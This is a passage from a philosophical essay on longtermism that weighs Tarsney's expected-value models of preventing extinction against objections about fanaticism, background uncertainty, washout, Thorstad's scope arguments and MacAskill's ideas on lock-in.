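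Tarsney suggests that the outcomes giving L its advantage over N could have a joint probability of 10^-18 or less. Someone more optimistic might put p at 10^-7 and think settlement, high speeds, enormous value per star and a very low r are each more likely than not. She might then have to ignore a probability of 10^-8 or more before preferring N. Tarsney warns against taking either number too literally. The measure also gives high scores to some ordinary choices in which two options are almost tied.

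The estimates also depend on what counts as an outcome. They define it as the difference the money makes, which is almost always nothing. If an outcome is instead the whole history of the world, L slightly raises a probability of survival that may already be quite high. Cutting 10^-18 of probability from the tails would then barely reduce L's advantage. With the cautious credences and even odds of surviving the next 1,000 years, we would have to discard about the best three ten-millionths of all possible futures before N came out ahead.

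### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever the payoff. His central argument is that people who maximize expected value can needlessly ruin themselves by taking one long shot after another. The usual defence of maximizing expected value is that it almost certainly does better than any rival rule over a long enough series of independent choices. For a probability of 2×10^-20, the series would have to include about 50 billion billion grants to produce one expected success. Even that many grants would not make success likely, because the same rate of ENEs applies to all of them, and if it is too high, they all fail.

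Monton's threshold is 5×10^-16, according to Thorstad. Tarsney's p, the chance of preventing extinction, is 40 times higher, but the joint probability of 2×10^-20 is 25,000 times lower. Monton's rule therefore excludes L only if we apply it to the chance that we both prevent extinction and live in a world where doing so is valuable enough, rather than to p alone.

Thorstad also quotes a reply from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think we should consider what society can do rather than what one donor can. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride does not seem fanatical, even though the risk of death is only about one in a million. But the reply only helps if their higher estimate is right. On Tarsney's cautious p, $1 billion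 raises the joint probability to 2×10^-17, still below Monton's threshold.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a different argument, that evidence about very improbable outcomes is often too coarse to give them definite probabilities, and that this sometimes justifies treating their probabilities as zero. Tarsney's p is open to this doubt because it rests on a guess about what all of humanity's efforts could achieve. We could not determine by observation whether the right figure is 2×10^-14 or 2×10^-16.

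Another argument against fanaticism, which Kosonen includes in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, is that fanatical preferences can be exploited. Suppose a gamble saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Its expected value is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore prefer another play of the gamble to any result she got, and would pay to exchange one for the other. An opponent could charge her for the exchange every time.

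### The case against ignoring them

Refusing to be fanatical also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory permits us to risk everything for a tiny chance of a vast payoff. A timid theory sometimes requires us to refuse a very slight increase in risk, however much it would increase the payoff. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

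Suppose someone can exchange a guaranteed benefit for a 99 per cent chance of a benefit many times larger. Each further exchange lowers the probability by 1 per cent of its current level, again in return for a far larger benefit. Each exchange looks reasonable, but after about 4,500 of them, the chance of getting anything is 2×10^-20. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must reject at least one of the exchanges or deny that a chain of improvements is itself an improvement.

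Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with the Egyptology argument. Suppose we avoid fanaticism by letting additional value count for less and less as the total value of the world increases. How much a new benefit matters then depends on how much value there already is, including how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A donor might have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity, even though nothing she does could affect ancient Egypt. Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism. But his argument assumes that we can ignore whatever our choice does not affect. Kosonen notes that this principle, in its general form, is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, a very modest principle of rational choice.

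In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that we cannot fully satisfy our intuitions against fanaticism without having circular preferences. Imagine a minister who would always rather save one more life for certain than prevent a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. After she makes this choice a million times, she has saved a million lives, but the catastrophe is certain. Although she preferred each step to the one before, she must also prefer the starting point to the end.

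This matters for L because reducing an existing risk has the same form as the minister's choice. A rule against pursuing improbable prizes does not automatically imply that we should ignore small changes in the probability of extinction. But the argument does not establish fanaticism, and Tarsney thinks that even a weak version of it needs more contentious premises.

### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tries to explain, without relying on an arbitrary threshold, when we may decline a long shot. He starts from the principle that rational people should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. This principle alone does not settle the choice between N and a long shot, because N is more likely to produce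 at least one valon and the long shot is more likely to produce a million.

The situation changes if what matters is the total value of the world. Most of that total is independent of our choice, and we are very uncertain how large it is. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. Let B be the unknown background value, and suppose that N adds one valon for certain while the long shot adds V valons with probability q and nothing otherwise. N lifts the total to some level x only if B falls short of x by no more than one valon. The long shot can make up a shortfall of as much as V, but only with probability q. It therefore does at least as well as N at every level if

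q × P(x − V ≤ B < x) ≥ P(x − 1 ≤ B < x) for every x.

As an illustration, suppose B follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls away exponentially on both sides, with a spread of σ valons. The condition then becomes

q ≥ (1 − e^(−1/σ)) / (1 − e^(−V/σ)).

If σ is far larger than V, the right-hand side is close to 1/V, and the long shot dominates whenever its expected value qV is clearly above one valon. If V is far larger than σ, the right-hand side is close to 1/σ, so a long shot with a probability below 1/σ cannot dominate N, no matter how large its payoff. Background uncertainty can therefore make ordinary long shots obligatory while leaving extreme ones optional. The long shot would never dominate if the distribution were normal, because a normal distribution's tails thin out faster.

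For a probability of 10^-8, σ would have to be at least 10^8 valons, about as much welfare as humanity now produces in 170 years. Uncertainty about how good or bad the lives of past people and animals were could easily be that large. For a probability of 2×10^-20, σ would have to be 5×10^19 valons. A fully settled Milky Way would take more than 8,000 years to produce that much, even with 300 million people per star. Someone could be that uncertain if they think there may be many advanced civilizations elsewhere, but not if they are confident that the rest of the universe is empty.

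Tarsney concludes that our background uncertainty is probably large enough that even opponents of fanaticism must choose L when it has the higher expected value. He calls such cases borderline, however, because other reasonable estimates would make L merely optional. He also has to accept that uncertainty about distant things we cannot affect can change what we ought to do, which is close to what Wilkinson finds absurd.

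Tarsney has since defended the more permissive position that rational people may, within limits, be fairly willing or fairly unwilling to take long shots. He still thinks background uncertainty will often lead both kinds of people to choose the option with the highest expected value.

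## Whether effects last and whether they stay good

Tarsney assumes in his models that survival is better than extinction and asks how long the difference lasts. Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we can rely on survival being better, or on the difference lasting, very far into the future. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (2025), he argues that effects a billion or more years from now should have no influence at all on what we do.

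One of his arguments, drawn from physics, is that if the universe lasts forever, random fluctuations will eventually produce new galaxies, and the tiny disturbances people cause today will affect what happens in them. Every action then has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. Giving $1 million to charity and burning down a neighbour's house both have an expected value of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a 0.1 per cent credence in such a universe makes an action's expected value undefined.

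This counts as much against N as against L. Tarsney avoids the problem by assuming that the choice makes no difference after the date T. Schwitzgebel thinks such a cutoff is reasonable. But he adds that if longtermists justify it by their ignorance of what comes later, they accept that ignorance can be a reason to disregard part of the future, and they may then have to set the cutoff much earlier.

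### Dolphins and nuclear war

Suppose humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years. Schwitzgebel imagines that a planet with people and other thriving species produces X units of value a year, a planet with thriving animals but no people produces X/100, and a planet wrecked by a human catastrophe produces X/200. Over a billion years, the total is about 5 million X if people destroy themselves after 10,000 years, and 10 million X if they stop having children now and leave the planet to dolphins and other animals.

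On the same figures, a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the full billion years is enough to reverse this result and make staying better. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that if we left, a gentler and less technological species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos, and it might have a better chance than we do of lasting a billion years.

His other example is a nuclear war that has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity but otherwise frightens the survivors into being more careful. If their caution lowers the extinction risk from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent.

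Schwitzgebel thinks these stories are no harder to believe than the one in which research on existential risk secures a good future, and that we have no good way to choose between them. He does not recommend extinction or nuclear war. But he acknowledges that if our credences were 50.1 per cent that an action does good over a billion years and 49.9 per cent that it does harm, the enormous stakes could justify the action. He therefore needs a very strong conclusion, and suggests that the credences should balance exactly or that expected value reasoning fails for such questions.

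In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of Schwitzgebel's argument, Chappell denies that the possible good and bad effects balance. A nuclear war might teach the survivors a lesson, but it is more likely to leave them with less knowledge and less ability to solve problems. Chappell thinks that health, wealth and education improve humanity's prospects by default, and that we need a special reason to think otherwise in a particular case. In the comments on Chappell's post, Schwitzgebel replied that such a reason is easy to find, since technology has plausibly made self-destruction more likely in the twenty-first century than in the seventeenth. Chappell accepted this about certain technologies, but not about human capacities in general.

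Tarsney's result depends more on when we become clueless about the future than on whether we are clueless about the year one billion. Schwitzgebel thinks a nuclear war would plausibly be bad overall for the next thousand years, and on that basis he supports much of what longtermists recommend. He places the point beyond which we should ignore the future somewhere between a thousand and a billion years away, and mentions 10,000 years, a million and ten million as possibilities. In the cubic growth model, L is worth at most 0.14 valons if we stop counting at t = 10,000, even if no ENE ever occurs, but it could be worth 14 million if we stop at a million years.

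### A billion years of compounding

Even if we could tell which actions help, Schwitzgebel thinks their expected effects after a billion years would be negligible. A donation can lead to more happy lives in a billion years only if an unbroken chain of events connects the two. A break in this chain corresponds to an exogenous nullifying event (ENE) in Tarsney's models. If the chance of a break is 50 per cent per century, the chance that the chain lasts a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000.

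That corresponds to an r of about 0.007 per year, roughly 50 times the break-even rate in the cubic growth model. At that rate, L would be worth about a week of healthy life, so N would be far better.

Schwitzgebel also considers a much lower rate, where the chain has to survive a thousand events, one every million years on average, with a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each one. He calls even this extremely optimistic, and it makes the chance of lasting a billion years 10^-1000. But r is then only 2.3×10^-6, and L is worth about 7 million valons in the cubic growth model, with 99 per cent of the value arriving within three million years. So L can have the higher expected value, as Tarsney argues, even if Schwitzgebel is right that we should ignore the year one billion.

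The same is true of the risk in Schwitzgebel's earlier version, which was 1 per cent per century. He pointed out that humanity could not survive a million years at that rate, but the rate equals an r of about 10^-4, at which L is still worth 3.3 valons.

Schwitzgebel's most generous assumptions are less favourable to his conclusion. He grants a 1 per cent chance that humanity gets through the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates existential risk and secures good values, after which the chain breaks with a probability of 1 per cent per million years. The chain then has a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a further billion years, which he considers far too small to matter. This corresponds to an r of 10^-8, at which L is 449 billion valons in the cubic growth model. About 99 per cent of this arrives within a billion years, but the rest is still more than 4 billion valons, or over 40 million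 after multiplying by his 1 per cent.

The remainder is so large because, in the model, civilization occupies about 10^15 stars by then. Tarsney acknowledges that the model overstates how many stars are available at such distances, but it would have to overstate the number enormously for the 40 million valons to become negligible. Someone who accepts a rate of 10^-8 therefore also needs to doubt space settlement on this scale. If civilization stays in the Solar System, L is worth only 1.2 valons at that rate, all of it within 500 million years.

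Chappell complains that critics such as Schwitzgebel and Thorstad neglect uncertainty about which model is right, and praises Tarsney for taking it seriously. In *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, he suggested that civilization might become secure by spreading to other stars, or through an AI powerful enough to stop people from destroying themselves. Schwitzgebel conceded in the comments that a credence of about 1 per cent in long-term survival might be reasonable, but later said he was still wavering.

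Over a billion years, even a tiny credence in a very low rate matters a great deal. A one-in-a-million credence in an r of 10^-10 adds about 9×10^-7 to the probability that the chain is still intact, twice as much as Schwitzgebel's generous scenario. A sceptic can object that we have no basis for such a credence, but that objection concerns cluelessness rather than compounding.

### How many decisions depend on the far future

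In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that far-future effects may determine the best choice in some decisions, but argues that there are far fewer such decisions than longtermists suppose. He disputes the claim that the best option is often one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of anything else we could do.

He thinks most actions show what he calls rapid diminution, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls so quickly as its size increases that huge effects add little to the expected total. His evidence comes from research on whether historical events had lasting consequences. Half a century after American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Some studies report lasting effects, for example that the African slave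 trade reduced social trust. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events also had enormous effects at the time.

Thorstad uses "washing out" more narrowly, to mean that possible good and bad effects cancel out. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilization, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. He adds that people are unaware of many of their best options. Perhaps treating exactly the right 17 children for blindness on the right days would greatly improve the long-term future, but a donor who cannot identify those children and days will in practice choose among half a dozen charities.

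Thorstad makes an exception for the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and extinction is permanent. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, assuming 10^13 future lives, one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. Those inputs give about $42,000 instead, which is more than GiveWell's best charities need to save a life today. The survey still costs far less per life than those charities on larger estimates of the number of future lives, which go as high as 10^55.

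Longtermism may need only one such option. Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether leading longtermists had answered Thorstad. The economist Philip Trammell replied that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring. If that does more good in the long term than the best GiveWell charity does in the short term, long-term effects determine where every such dollar should go, however many other options fail. Trammell also questioned the evidence on bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, but the bombs may have shifted the cities' growth by ten years, and that shift could last.

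Other commenters objected that most longtermists prioritise risks from AI, where Thorstad's doubts are much stronger, and that asteroid monitoring may already have the money it needs. Trammell agreed that objections like the one about funding could defeat the argument, but pointed out that Thorstad's paper does not include them. Trammell's reply succeeds against the paper, but it makes the scope of longtermism depend on whether a few programmes can still use more money.

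Thorstad also considers whether one good option could determine everyday choices, since anyone can buy a cheaper breakfast cereal and donate the savings. He thinks this depends on how much better the option is than the alternatives. If it is better by 10 or 20 orders of magnitude, even trivial savings matter mainly for their effect on the far future, but this is less plausible if the advantage is only a few orders of magnitude. On Tarsney's lower bound of 47 valons, L is better than N by less than two orders of magnitude, while on the bounds that combine Dyson spheres with a low r, it is better by eleven.

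Thorstad thinks his objections probably apply to most other work on existential risk too. Philanthropists may be unable to redirect large industries, and trying to do so can backfire. He notes that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make AI development safer, but may instead have helped fund dangerous systems.

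### What might last besides survival

Tarsney infers that the effects of preventing extinction probably last longer than those of reforming institutions or values, since reforms are easier to undo or to achieve later. In the cubic growth model, if r were 10^-4 for a reform and 10^-5 for L, the reform would have to be 10,000 times as likely to succeed as L, or 10,000 times as important, to be worth as much.

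The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this contrast is too sharp. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), he argues that extinction is less final than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization before Earth became uninhabitable. Even if all life on Earth died, he thinks there would be around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our region. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lives here, and might be worth 75 per cent less than we would otherwise think.

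These replacements are positive ENEs, and they may arrive too late to matter much. A 50 per cent chance spread evenly over 500 million years is a rate of 1.4×10^-9 per year. In the cubic growth model, a rate this low would barely affect L's value unless all other ENEs were also extremely rare.

MacAskill also argues that values and institutions could become as lasting as extinction. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, to arrive this century and greatly speed up technological progress. A government could then give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with control over the police and army. The government could store copies of the system in several places and use the original to check that later versions kept the same goal. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way.

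Societies also change because people die and their children think differently. MacAskill suggests that rulers might prevent this by living indefinitely or copying their minds. With that ability, Stalin could have filled the Politburo with copies of himself. Rulers might also design new people, or AI systems, to share their values. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a religious or political belief.

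Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even without a world government. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever owns them at the start can keep them. The rule for first allocating them would then matter for as long as civilization lasts. "Finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest.

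A government could secure permanent control in stages. If it is safe for 10 years, it might use them to make itself safe for another 20, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. It undermines Schwitzgebel's calculation, because the risk per year keeps falling. A government would need 27 such periods to last a billion years. With a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of surviving them all.

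Nobody knows whether a regime could keep doubling its period of safety. Schwitzgebel thinks a rigid system might increase existential risk because it could not adapt to unforeseen problems. He also doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent successors to our values forever. MacAskill's proposals partly address both doubts, since advanced AI might foresee most problems and rulers might design successors who had no wish to rebel. But a population designed never to rebel is hardly the creative one that Schwitzgebel thinks longtermists want to preserve.

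MacAskill is not confident that these events will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This supports a low r for some reforms, but a donor comparing such a reform with L still needs to estimate p, which depends on how much $1 million would change the outcome.

### Whether a lasting civilization stays good

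Tarsney finds one worry about importance more compelling than doubts about tractability. Civilization might last for millions of years while the things that make it good do not. It might alternate between good and bad institutions, economic systems or moral norms, or drift among them unpredictably. Saving it would then make a lasting difference, but the expected value of that difference would be close to zero.

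Tarsney replies that this would take an improbable coincidence, because the good and bad possibilities would have to cancel almost exactly. The reply is strong at an r of 10^-6. L is then worth 47 million valons if civilization is always good, so N is better only if civilization's average value is less than a 47-millionth of that level. At an r of 10^-4, L is worth only 3.3 valons even if civilization is always good. N is then better if civilization spends more than about 35 per cent of its time in states as bad as the good ones are good, which would not be much of a coincidence.

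Drift can also make the difference fade. Suppose civilization is good when the far future begins and switches between good and equally bad states once every 10,000 years on average. After many switches, the two states are about equally likely, so the expected value of civilization's existence shrinks as e^(−0.0002t), just as if r were higher by 0.0002. That increase alone exceeds the break-even rate, so L is worth at most a fifth of a valon, even if civilization never ends.

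Complete cancellation requires switches in both directions to be equally frequent. If good periods last 1 per cent longer than bad ones, civilization keeps about half a per cent of its full value on average. At an r of 10^-6, that makes L worth more than 200,000 valons. But if the bad periods last longer, L does enormous expected harm. Tarsney's appeal to coincidence shows that a value near zero is unlikely, but not that the value is positive. Lock-in of the kind MacAskill describes would stop the drift, but it could happen under a dictator, and MacAskill thinks people who seize that much power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

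Cluelessness is harder to answer in this way, because our credences in good and bad outcomes can balance even if the outcomes themselves do not. In his exchange with Chappell, Schwitzgebel gave the example of the number of stars, which must be either odd or even. We can give each a probability of one half without supposing any coincidence. If we know equally little about whether distant civilizations will be good or bad, the expected value of saving ours is zero.

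Schwitzgebel admits that exact symmetry is difficult to defend in a case this complicated. Even weak evidence, such as the fact that people generally try to improve their own lives, would break it. If the probability of a good civilization were 50.1 per cent and that of an equally bad one 49.9 per cent, L would be worth about 95,000 valons at r = 10^-6, but less than a hundredth of a valon at r = 10^-4.

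A sceptic might respond that our evidence is too poor to support a figure as precise as 50.1 per cent. If the evidence supports any figure from 49 to 51 per cent, L's expected value when r is 10^-6 could be from minus 950,000 to plus 950,000 valons. Tarsney suspects that longtermism would be harder to defend without precise probabilities.
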